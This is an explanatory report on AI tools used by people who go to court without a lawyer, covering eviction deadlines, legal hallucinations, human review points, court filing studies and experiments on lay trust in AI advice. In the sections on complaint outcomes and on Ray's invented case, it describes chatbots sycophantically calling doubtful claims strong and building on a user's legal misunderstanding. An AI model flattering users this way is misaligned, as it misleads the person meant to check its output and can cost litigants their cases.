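# Human oversight of AI tools used by people who go to court without a lawyer

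## Going to court without a lawyer, and where a person can check the AI

A self-represented litigant is a person who takes part in a court case without a lawyer. The usual American term is "pro se", and the English one is "litigant in person". These litigants now use AI to learn court procedure, draft their papers and understand judgments, but the AI is sometimes wrong. One response is human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a named person, the reviewer, must check, approve or correct what the AI produces, or can stop it. The reviewer may be a lawyer, a trained adviser, a court employee or the litigant.

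Roughly 20 million civil cases reach US state courts each year, and in about 75% of them at least one side has no lawyer, according to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*. No full count exists. *How Many SRLs?* (2019), a brief from the Self-Represented Litigation Network (SRLN), traces the 75% to sampling and anecdotal reports from courts. The National Center for State Courts (2015), a research body that serves the state courts, studied a large sample of 925,344 non-family cases that ended between July 2012 and June 2013 in ten urban counties, about 5% of the national caseload. In 76% of them at least one party was self-represented, usually the defendant. The evidence behind the figure is therefore old and urban, though nothing suggests that the true share is small.

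Americans have no general right to a lawyer in a civil case, and a lawyer often costs more than the case is worth. Three-quarters of the judgments in that sample were for less than $5,200. The other side frequently has a lawyer anyway. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) reports that in the Tennessee county that includes Memphis, lawyers represent 91% of landlords in eviction cases and 5% of tenants.

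### One eviction, step by step

A person who brings a case has to pick a legal claim and a court that can hear it, then write the complaint, which is the document that starts a civil case. After that come delivery to the other side in the way the rules require, proof of the facts, and an order to read and obey. AI has made the drafting easy. National Center for State Courts' *Is GenAI revolutionizing court filings?* reproduces a petition against a building contractor that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote from a three-sentence prompt. The homeowner has only to fill in the blanks and make minor changes. (Contract filings have risen, but the Center had no data on whether the people filing them used AI.)

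Defendants have less choice and less time. Dana, an invented example, rents an apartment in Visalia, California. She owes two months' rent, and her heating has not worked since the winter.

The first paper Dana gets is a notice from her landlord, with perhaps three days to pay or leave. It is not yet a court case, although many tenants think it is, according to the law professor Jim Greiner in Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), a podcast from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab. A chatbot can help by explaining the notice in plain language. But if Dana types "my landlord is suing me, how do I respond?" and the chatbot answers without correcting her, she may spend her three days drafting a response to a lawsuit that has not been filed.

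The lawsuit begins when someone hands her a summons and a complaint for "unlawful detainer", California's term for eviction. According to Tulare County Superior Court's *Unlawful Detainer (Eviction)* (2026), she then has ten court days to file an answer, not counting weekends, court holidays or the day she receives the papers. If she gets them on Thursday 6 August 2026, her last day is Thursday 20 August. If the server instead leaves them with another adult at her home and mails a copy the same day, she has ten calendar days followed by ten court days, until Friday 28 August. A phone call or a letter to the court does not count as an answer.

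The answer is a form on which Dana must deny what she disputes, tick the defences that apply and explain each one. A broken heater can support a defence, because landlords must provide habitable premises. Help with wording could be very useful to her, and leaving out the heater could hurt her case, because the judge may never hear about it.

Next, an adult who is not a party to the case must mail a copy to the landlord and sign a proof of service, which Dana files. Either side can then request a trial, where Dana will need evidence such as photographs, messages and rent records. If she wins, she has to read the judgment closely, because it may set conditions for staying. If she files nothing, the landlord can ask for a default judgment, which is a judgment against someone who did not respond in time. The sheriff can lock her out about a week after delivering the lock-out notice. She can ask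 the court to undo the default, but only up to two days before the lock-out date.

### How the AI produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeating that prediction, each time taking in the question and everything written so far. Further training makes it more likely to give replies that people judge helpful. This process doesn't require looking up the rule for Tulare County. The training text on eviction deadlines comes from many states and many years, and a wrong number reads as fluently as a right one. False content that an AI presents as fact is called a hallucination.

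In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches chosen documents for passages that match the question, then passes the best matches to the model, which writes its answer from them. Many general chatbots now do something similar with web pages. This helps a good deal if the right passage is in the collection, the search finds it and the output reflects it correctly. According to *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), errors can start in the retrieval, in the writing or in the interaction of the two.

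Dana's deadline shows how retrieval can lead to a wrong answer even when the source is real and supports it. In April 2024 Legal Services of Northern California, a legal aid organisation, issued an eviction packet with a five-day deadline, which was then the law. Its February 2026 packet gives ten days. If Dana asks her question on Friday 14 August and the system fetches the older packet, the answer will put her deadline at 13 August. She may well give up, even though she would still have four court days left after that Friday.

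In other cases, the model has the right document but misstates it or overstates what it supports, which *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) calls intrinsic hallucination.

Published error rates go out of date quickly. In 2024 Dahl and colleagues measured hallucination rates between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) on questions about federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) repeats these figures but notes how far models have improved since. According to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), Magesh and colleagues found that retrieval-based research tools sold to lawyers produced hallucinated content over 17% of the time. These numbers don't describe current systems, and neither study tested people like Dana. Still, as late as April 2026, hallucinations turned up in filings by prominent law firms, which have staff who can check for them.

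### Errors that look different on the page

Invented court decisions are the errors that make the news, but they are also the easiest to find, because a reviewer can search for the case and see that it isn't there. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls them the simplest failure and argues that a legal claim can be unreliable even when its citation is real. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test set for legal AI, has separate categories for fabricated sources, real sources that the AI misapplies, and real sources whose rank or territory it gets wrong.

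Dana needs the rules that apply in her court, so a Tennessee rule or a Los Angeles ordinance is useless to her. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI Tools, Self-Represented Litigants, and the Future of Access to Justice* describes a webinar for courts where speakers warned that even divisions in the same courthouse may handle identical filings differently.

A person can miss a deadline because of a wrong rule, a counting mistake under the right rule, or a correct count based on a wrong fact, such as how the person received the papers. Checking the citation can catch only the wrong rule.

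A reviewer who has only the draft can't tell that a defence is missing. Every sentence in Dana's draft could be true even if it left out the heating, so somebody has to ask her about the apartment. Misleading emphasis is a milder form of the same problem. Four paragraphs on the landlord's rudeness and one line on the heating contain nothing false, but they make her defence easy to miss. The webinar speakers had also seen this risk in AI drafts that reframe a person's story or drop relevant history.

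Alaska's court system drafted traffic-light categories for the risk of AI requests several times and found the task very hard, because the same use can move from low risk to high risk with the context. Its administrative director, Stacey Marz, described the attempt in a webinar reported in Thomson Reuters Institute's *When courts meet GenAI* (2026). For example, "Explain this paper to me" is a harmless request on the day a notice arrives, but Dana could lose her home if she makes it on the tenth court day after a summons and the explanation leaves out the deadline.

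### Where a person can step in

A designer can put a human check at several points between the source documents and the judge. The table applies each to Dana's case.

| Point of checking | Who checks | What the check could catch | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the sources | The lawyers or court staff behind the tool | The outdated five-day packet | A misreading of a good source |
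| Testing before release | Experts with trial questions | A deadline error that keeps recurring | Facts peculiar to Dana, later changes in the law |
| Approving each output | A lawyer or adviser, before Dana sees it | The wrong rule, a lopsided draft | A defence nobody asked her about |
| Sampling afterwards | Staff who read past conversations | Patterns of error, in time for later users | Dana's own case, which may be over |
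| Referral to a human | An adviser or lawyer who takes over | The heating, by asking | Cases the system never refers |
| The user's own approval | Dana | Wrong dates and facts about her home | Wrong law that sounds right |
| The court | A clerk or judge | Incomplete forms, invented cases | Defences she never raised |

Testing is expensive at the start and again whenever the law changes, but it adds no cost per question. Approving every output takes a reviewer's time on each question, and Dana has to wait while her ten days run. The court's check comes last, when a mistake may already have done harm, but courts can sometimes catch errors earlier. For example, Stanford researchers and the Los Angeles court are working on an AI tool that helps staff find legal errors in default judgments before the court enters them.

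When someone uses a general chatbot to prepare court papers, usually nobody else checks its work before filing. California Courts' *Using AI?* (2025) lists drafting court papers and understanding the steps in a case among the things AI may help with. California Courts' *Using AI for Your Court Case?* makes the litigant responsible for checking the result: "You must make sure all court papers are correct, even if AI helped." Litigants can check the facts better than anyone else available, but they are probably the least able to check the law.

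A human reviewer may also miss the AI's mistakes, and the approval rate doesn't show how often this happens. The approval rate is the share of outputs that a reviewer passes without change, while the catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and stops. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and the reviewer passes 92 and stops eight, four of which were wrong. The approval rate is 92%, which can be mistaken for evidence of a good tool and careful supervision. The catch rate is only 40%, because the reviewer approved six of the ten wrong answers.

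### Legal information and legal advice

Courts are also limited in the help they can offer, whether through a clerk or a chatbot, because many places reserve legal advice for lawyers. Legal advice concerns what a particular person should do, while legal information is a general statement of law or procedure. John Greacen proposed this distinction as a guide for American court staff in 1995, and in *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice* (2022) he counted 38 states, plus the District of Columbia, with policies or training based on it. By his rule of thumb, staff can answer questions that begin with "who", "what", "when", "where" or "how", but must decline those that involve "should" or "whether".

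A clerk can therefore hand Dana the answer form, write down what she dictates and point out that she left a section blank. The clerk cannot suggest what to write there or tell her that the heating is worth raising. Arkansas Judiciary's *Giving Legal Advice Versus Providing Legal Information* (2025), a training document, classes calculating a filing deadline as advice, but classes referring a litigant to the relevant rule as information. On that view, staff may not calculate the deadline for a litigant, even though it is the calculation where a mistake would harm her most.

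Greacen bases the distinction between information and advice on impartiality, because a court must not coach one side. He saw little danger that court staff would misinform people, since lawyers themselves ask staff how procedures work. That reason doesn't apply to a chatbot, so a court that offers one has to worry about its accuracy as well as keep it from telling Dana what she should do, which is what she most wants to know. The distinction also restricts the human reviewer. The National Center for State Courts' *How to talk to your court users about AI* encourages staff to help people correct draft pleadings, but only within local policy on information and advice, so a clerk who spots the missing defence may have to keep quiet about it. Maryland is an exception, because its court-sponsored self-help centres give limited legal advice.

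### What a lawyer changes

Even a perfectly accurate answer doesn't guarantee a better result in court. Dana has to rely on it sensibly, which people don't always do. Overreliance means acting on wrong output after trusting it too much. Dana may also do everything right and still lose because she does owe the rent. The strongest evidence on court results comes from randomized trials that use a lottery to decide who gets a human lawyer.

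*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), by D. James Greiner, Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy, reports the randomized trial usually used as a benchmark. It covered 129 tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts District Court. All the tenants had access to limited help, including instruction on how to fill in the answer form. Some were then chosen by lottery to be offered a legal aid lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. In cases mainly about money, tenants offered a lawyer received payments or rent waivers worth an average of 9.4 months' rent, compared with 1.9 months for the others.

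People in the comparison group had help with their forms, roughly what a good AI drafting tool provides, and they still kept their homes half as often. This is a reason to doubt that better paperwork alone would close the gap.

A companion trial, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy's *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012), had a different result. It compared full representation in a Massachusetts Housing Court with help from a "lawyer for the day", who assists tenants at the courthouse. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports in *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* that across 184 cases, tenants in the two groups were equally likely to keep the right to their homes. J-PAL suggests that the lawyer-for-the-day programme may have been unusually strong, or that forceful mediation and a judge who encouraged settlement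 may have left lawyers little room to change the outcome. An older New York experiment, put online in 2024 as *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, found a large effect. Courts issued final judgments against 22% of represented tenants and 51% of the others.

The later Memphis trial by Caspi and Rafkin is much bigger and has an almost untreated control group. A lottery offered lawyers to 307 tenants, while 833 controls got only a little information about their rights. Having a lawyer cut eviction judgments within 180 days by 22.5 percentage points, from 61%. After the local emergency rent fund closed midway through the study, the effect shrank to 8 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Splitting the sample reduces statistical power, so a modest lasting effect remains possible, but the drop was large and statistically significant.

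The two economists said on Proof Over Precedent that the lawyers first asked for a postponement and then sought money from the rent fund, because Memphis tenants have few legal defences. A chatbot could have told a tenant that the fund existed, but getting the money often also required a lease, a ledger of unpaid rent and a landlord willing to provide them.

Few places have enough lawyers to represent everyone who needs one. Kansas City gives tenants a right to counsel, but *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program* (Wang, McMurtry and Han, 2026) reports that legal service providers there still have too few staff to meet demand. Without an AI tool, many tenants would have only a court website or a relative to turn to, or no help at all.

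## Complaints drafted with general chatbots, and how their cases end

A litigant who drafts a complaint with a general chatbot is usually the only reviewer before filing. There does not appear to be any research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-written legal text, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026). They certainly start at a disadvantage. As *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out, they lack the commercial databases in which lawyers look up cases, and they often don't know that AI can invent one. (Courts can penalise them for false citations anyway.)

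Some errors also start with litigants, who describe their problems in everyday terms and may misunderstand the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that the most worrying outcome, and probably the most likely, is that the model accepts the misunderstanding and builds on it. For example, Ray, an invented warehouse worker who lost his job at 61, believes that firing someone without warning is illegal. In most of the United States, it is legal. A chatbot could turn his belief into a fluent complaint with several citations. It might never ask about the manager who kept asking when he would retire, even though those questions could support an age discrimination claim. Ray will probably approve the draft because it matches what he already thinks.

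Three studies from 2026 measure how many people now sue without a lawyer, how many complaints look AI-written, or both. They mostly cover plaintiffs, and two cover only federal courts, so their results may not apply to a tenant like Dana, who has to answer a complaint in a state court.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding cases brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases had a self-represented litigant. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025.

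Nearly all of the growth comes from plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. All but six states had more self-represented cases in fiscal 2025 than in any year before AI. Vermont is an outlier because a group of immigration litigants chose to file there for strategic reasons, but leaving it out doesn't change the overall pattern.

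The two economists expected AI to matter most in cases where most of the work is writing the court papers. They divided 86 types of case into "simple" and "complex" ones, and found the rise in self-representation almost entirely in the simple group, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. In complex types such as patent cases, the share of people without a lawyer barely changed. This fits the AI explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a type of case counts as simple if many people already brought it without a lawyer before AI, and anything that encourages self-representation might have its largest effect there.

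In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked at about 2.8 million federal filings and found a similar break in the trend. Before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer was rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Afterwards it rose by about three points a year. There was no statistically significant jump at the release, which is consistent with people taking up the tool gradually.

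### Other explanations for the rise

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy's paper credits AI with a change that has older causes. One possible cause is economic distress. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. That would increase the number of self-represented defendants, but the number in federal courts fell slightly. Hardship might still lead people to sue, for example over a foreclosure, or to sue without a lawyer when they would once have hired one.

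Georgetown Law reads the paper's data as showing that the share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, which would mean that a bad economy can produce a large increase without AI. Shah and Levy instead describe the share as hovering around 11% throughout those years.

The other possible explanation is politics. Since early 2025, federal agencies have brought fewer cases on behalf of the public. For example, by October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost most of its lawyers. This could well have added to the figures for 2025. But it can't explain the 3.1-point rise in the self-represented share in fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of government. That rise was larger than the one in 2025.

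Shah and Levy acknowledge that they don't identify a causal effect, because everyone with an internet connection got access to the new models at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. They argue only that, after twenty stable years, the break is hard to explain unless AI played some part, although their conclusion is less careful and calls the increase "technology-driven". Their argument relies on a before-and-after comparison and a judgement about what else changed in between. AI probably did contribute, but these data can't show how much.

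### Looking for AI in the complaints

The text of the complaints is more direct evidence. Shah and Levy randomly selected 200 federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The flagged share rose to 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The last figure represents 36 of 200 complaints, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 13% to 24%.

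The 18% comes from a sample that mixes complaints by self-represented plaintiffs with complaints by lawyers, although Georgetown Law describes it as a sample of self-represented plaintiffs. The documents come from a public archive to which users of a browser extension upload what they read. Many of these users are attorneys and journalists, so lawyers' complaints are probably over-represented. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the share of self-represented plaintiffs who use it is higher than 18%.

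Georgetown Law also distrusts the detector. Pangram's method is secret, the benchmark that the paper cites did not include legal text, and other detectors have wrongly flagged writing by people whose first language isn't English. The older complaints partly answer these objections, because they are legal texts from before ChatGPT was in wide use and Pangram wrongly flagged only one of them. But they can't show how much AI writing Pangram misses. In one study that Georgetown Law's response cites, paraphrasing AI text cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

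A detector's results also depend heavily on its settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a November 2026 study by the university's institute for human-centered AI and its RegLab, in which a detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints as the researchers changed its settings. A percentage from a detector therefore means little until someone has tested the detector on documents whose origin is known.

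The Stanford team used complaints from before ChatGPT as examples of human writing. For examples of AI writing, it used nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had caught invented citations, since a person is unlikely to have made those up. The team then estimated how many new complaints resembled the AI examples more than the human ones.

The Stanford study covers four state courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reported that more than a third of the civil complaints filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases, showed signs of AI drafting. Among self-represented plaintiffs in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of the complaints from attorneys there showed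 the same signs.

In at least one large county, AI drafting now seems to be the normal way to start a case without a lawyer. The method detects writing that resembles a chatbot's, so the 72% figure doesn't show how many complaints contain invented cases. Someone who checked every citation may still have kept the chatbot's sentences. The method may also miss drafts that people rewrote thoroughly.

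### How the flagged cases end

Of the three studies, only Cohen-Sasson's connects signs of AI in a complaint to what happened in the case. It uses three simple measures of the text instead of a commercial detector:

- **How much sentence length varies.** AI tends to write sentences of more even length than people do.
- **How often typical AI words occur.** These are words that turn up much more in AI text than in human writing.
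- **How varied the vocabulary is.** The measure takes a short stretch of text, such as 50 words, and works out what fraction of the words are different from one another. It then moves along the document and averages the results. AI text tends to score higher.

Each complaint gets a percentile rank on each of the three measures, and it gets the AI flag if those ranks average above 75. A complaint at the 95th percentile for even sentences, the 90th for AI words and the 50th for vocabulary averages about 78, so it gets the flag.

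Because some people wrote like this before chatbots existed, the study applies the same threshold to complaints from before ChatGPT and subtracts the share flagged there. The flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints written without a standard court form, and by 4.3 points among those on standard forms, which leave less room for AI prose.

The subtraction corrects the total but doesn't show which flagged complaints are false alarms. Among free-form complaints whose cases have ended, 406 of 2,317 (17.5%) have the flag. Compared with the 13.9-point rise, this suggests that perhaps one flagged complaint in five would have had the flag anyway, though the estimate is rough because the two figures come from slightly different samples. Such false alarms would tend to make any real difference between the groups look smaller.

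There is decent evidence that the flag detects something real. The three features increasingly appear together. Before ChatGPT, 2.08% of complaints scored in the top quarter on all three, about 1.3 times what chance would produce if the features were unrelated. Afterwards 8.31% did, or 2.6 times what chance would produce. A change in legal fashion might alter one feature, but a common source of text is a more natural explanation for all three. Flagged complaints also became more common as ChatGPT gained users, but this is weak evidence, because any two things that grew over those three years would show a similar match.

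The table compares flagged and unflagged free-form complaints filed after ChatGPT's release. All come from self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases or a mixed category of cases under other federal statutes.

| Cohen-Sasson's measure | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff appears in the sample for the first time | 79.4% | 70.2% |
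| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

At these rates, a 3,000-word complaint would have about 18 citations if flagged and 13 if not. The count covers citations to court decisions, statutes and regulations, including any that are false or irrelevant. The flagged complaints look more like a lawyer's work, but courts dismissed them more often and earlier.

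The win rates are much less informative. Only 47 flagged cases ended in a clear judgment for one side, so the 6.4% win rate represents three wins. One more win would have raised it to 8.5%, just above the unflagged group's rate. Cohen-Sasson therefore concludes that the data show neither an improvement nor a decline.

The dismissal category is also broad. It includes cases that the plaintiff stopped pursuing and cases in the wrong court, but excludes settlements and cases that the plaintiff chose to withdraw. Most of the gap lies in a residual class called "other dismissal". A higher dismissal rate therefore doesn't show that judges found the AI's legal arguments worse.

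### Why the dismissal gap may mislead

The biggest problem is that many recent cases are still pending. Suppose that half of all complaints are dismissed after six months and the other half settle after eighteen. All the complaints filed two years ago have finished, and their dismissal rate is 50%. Of those filed one year ago, only the dismissed ones have finished, so the dismissal rate among finished cases is 100%, even though half of the complaints will eventually settle.

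This affects the comparison in the table because AI use grew quickly, so flagged complaints are newer on average than unflagged ones. The finished cases among flagged complaints will therefore include too many quick dismissals. The comparison doesn't adjust for filing date, so part of the gap in dismissals and early endings would appear even if AI made no difference to anyone's case. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges the problem of pending cases and says a longer observation period is needed.

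To give every case the same amount of time, Shah and Levy count only cases filed at least 180 days before their data end, and look at what happened in each case's first 180 days. Their results therefore don't show how slower cases end. Measured this way, self-represented cases end about as quickly as they did before the pandemic, and in similar ways. Dismissals rose from about 60% of resolved cases before AI to 63% after it, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and losses fell from 19% to 13%. Wins stayed below 1%.

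Losses fell, while settlements and dismissals rose. Georgetown Law sees the fall in losses and the rise in settlements as a possible sign that people without lawyers are doing better, but that interpretation leaves out the dismissals, which are hardly a success for the plaintiff. The safest reading is that the overall pattern hasn't changed much.

This needn't contradict the dismissal gap in the table. Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before and after AI, whether or not a chatbot was used. If about 17.5% of complaints are flagged and courts dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only 1.3 points, which would be easy to miss in their data.

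If some of the gap is real, Cohen-Sasson offers three possible reasons for it. The first is that AI improves how a complaint reads but not its substance. Federal courts ask whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible. Ray's draft could cite ten decisions and still fail because he remembers facts that might have helped him but never typed them in.

A second possibility is that people now file cases they would once have dropped. When writing a complaint took weeks, many people with weak claims presumably gave up. If a chatbot can write one in minutes, more of them will file, and the average case will be weaker even if AI doesn't make any individual case worse. The high share of first-time plaintiffs is consistent with this, but they may also do worse than people who have been to court before, whether or not they use AI.

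The third explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A plaintiff whose chatbot calls a doubtful claim strong may sue when a frank adviser would have advised against it. Of the forms of overreliance, this one most concerns the litigant's role as reviewer, because the chatbot has flattered the person who is supposed to question its output. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't interview litigants or assess how strong their claims were.

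None of the three studies observes AI use directly, either. The unflagged group surely includes people who used a chatbot for research, translation or a first draft that they rewrote, so the studies compare complaints with obvious AI style to all the others. Careful users may edit their drafts and so land in the unflagged group, in which case the flagged group would show what happens when people barely check. That would bear on whether litigants can supervise AI themselves, but nobody has tested it. The Santa Clara figures suggest that a comparison group of people who don't use AI at all will soon be hard to find.

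Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who did not take part in the Stanford study, told Focal News that using AI in a document "doesn't imply anything about quality". Dan Ho, a co-author of the study, thinks AI could improve complaints from people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. He also worries about unreliable arguments that cite real cases. The filing studies are compatible with both his views.

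### Being able to file, and getting something from it

A complaint that the court accepts for filing opens a case but does not by itself get the plaintiff a remedy, such as money or a job back. Cohen-Sasson argues that AI has widened "access to drafting" without a matching increase in access to remedies.

That claim is about each case's chances, so more people could still win in total. Suppose 1% of self-represented plaintiffs win. If 20,000 sue, 200 win. If AI increases that number to 40,000 and the win rate stays at 1%, 400 win. AI has made nobody's case stronger, but 200 more people have won a judgment. Another 19,800 have sued without winning one, although some may have settled.

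Settlements seem to have followed a similar pattern. Shah and Levy find that settlements within the first 180 days of self-represented cases rose from roughly 390 per quarter before AI to over 900 by the second quarter of 2025. Dismissals in the same window rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. The totals don't show what the settlements were worth or which cases involved AI.

Whether the extra filings help the people who make them depends on what they would have done otherwise. Someone who would never have sued gains a chance of a remedy, but spends some months on the case and pays a $405 filing fee unless the court waives it. People who would otherwise have hired a lawyer may have lost a good case by filing alone. The number of cases with lawyers hasn't fallen much, which suggests that most of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued. But Shah and Levy point out that the totals would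 look the same if some people dropped their lawyers and new clients took their place.

The new plaintiffs also don't seem to be especially poor. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after it. The number of waivers may still have grown, since there are many more plaintiffs.

Filing a case may have value even for people who lose. Cohen-Sasson notes that they may care about being heard by a court, and that a person whose claim fails is in a different position from one who never got to make it. This seems right, but it's less comforting for someone like Ray, who might have had a good claim and lost because he filed the wrong one.

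None of these results can be compared with those from eviction cases in which a lottery decided who got a lawyer, because here people chose whether to use a chatbot and whether to sue.

### More work for the courts

When the litigant misses a mistake, the next person who can catch it is the opposing lawyer or someone at the court. Judges have to read self-represented litigants' complaints generously and often screen them for baseless claims, so these cases took up a lot of their attention even before AI.

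Shah and Levy measure the extra work by counting docket entries, the items in a court's record of a case, such as motions, replies, orders and hearing dates. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than self-represented cases did on average before AI. The average increase since late 2022 was 64%.

Most of the 158% increase comes from the number of cases, which by these figures must have risen by nearly 90% per court. The rest comes from entries per self-represented case, which rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries per case with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5, so self-represented cases now have only slightly more entries than represented ones. The figures cover the 54 of 94 federal districts with complete records.

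Georgetown Law objects to describing any of this as a burden that people without lawyers place on the courts. Filings by represented parties grew by nearly 8% between 2020 and 2025, and a handful of companies bring most of the predatory debt cases, hoping to win by default. The objection has some merit, because lawyers and companies can also use AI to file more, and represented cases still make up most of the federal docket. However, self-represented cases account for 59% of the growth in federal civil filings over the pre-AI average, so courts need to consider them when planning for the increase, without blaming people for using the only help they can afford.

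Docket entries are also a poor measure of effort, because a scheduling order that may take a minute counts the same as a long motion full of doubtful citations that may take a day. *Who Checks the Citations?* quotes a federal court's observation that AI makes it easier for self-represented litigants to write "voluminous pleadings". But *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even if there are more of them. A tidy, readable complaint can save a judge time even when the claim fails. So far the extra activity hasn't made cases last longer.

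Cohen-Sasson opposes banning litigants from using AI because a ban would be hard to enforce and would hurt the people AI helps. He recommends that courts train staff and sort incoming cases better. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or special procedures. They expect state courts, which handle over 90% of American civil litigation under simpler rules, to face greater pressure, but they have only begun to collect the data.

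## Experiments on whether lay people can judge AI legal advice

A litigant who reviews AI advice has to follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Someone who accepts every answer uses all the good advice but catches no errors, while someone who rejects every answer catches all the errors but gets no help. A fair test of lay reviewers therefore needs both right and wrong advice, and an experimenter who knows which is which.

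Almost no study of legal advice works this way. The best-known experiments come close by measuring whether people would feel confident acting on the advice.

### Willingness to act on advice

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments with 288 people living in the UK. With help from legal professionals, the researchers prepared 18 short legal questions inspired by real posts on a Reddit forum, six each on traffic, planning and property law. In one, a landlord threatens to evict a tenant over a dog after promising that a dog was fine. Both ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a lawyer who specialised in that area of law answered each question.

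In the first experiment, 100 participants each read all 18 questions, nine with the lawyer's answer and nine with the model's. They rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half of them saw a label saying whether a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. The second experiment repeated the version without labels with 78 new participants.

| Average willingness to act (1 to 9) | Model's advice | Lawyer's advice |
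|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no label | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, with label | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, no label | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Without a label, people were more willing to act on the model's advice in both experiments. The difference was small, at half a point on a nine-point scale in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second. With a label, there was no significant difference.

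Labeling the advice with its source seems to have raised ratings of the lawyers' advice by about half a point without lowering ratings of the model's. But the evidence that the label changed the gap between the two is weak. The result was barely statistically significant, and by the study's calculation the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if the label had an effect as if it had none.

In the third experiment, 110 people guessed who wrote each text, on a scale from "definitely LLM generated" to "definitely lawyer generated". They did slightly better than chance. Given one text by a lawyer and one by the model, the average participant would rate the lawyer's text as more likely to be by a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

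These results don't measure overreliance, because nobody checked whether the advice was correct. High ratings would be appropriate if it was. Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge this and leave accuracy to later work.

Two of the published examples suggest that accuracy could matter a lot here. In one, a council had told a homeowner to put up a plain timber fence instead of a coloured metal one. The model advised complying. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its material or colour except in special cases such as conservation areas. A reader could feel equally confident about either answer, but the two lead to different decisions about the fence. In the other example, the person asking garbled the name of a traffic law. The lawyer worked out which Act the person probably meant, while the model repeated the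 garbled name and based its answer on it.

It is unclear why people preferred the model's answers. Its answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average against 170) but harder to read according to a standard formula, so participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. The model is also old, and these ratings may not apply to newer models, which write differently and probably make fewer mistakes.

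### Solving a problem with AI

A more useful experiment would give non-lawyers a legal problem, let a random half of them use a current chatbot, and see which group makes better decisions. No such trial appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, Sargeant (2026) reviewed the evidence for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research. She found no study in any UK justice setting of how an AI-assisted process affected the person whose case it was.

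In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) ran a randomised trial of legal work with and without GPT-4. The AI made participants much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. But the participants were law students, who already have much of the knowledge that self-represented litigants lack.

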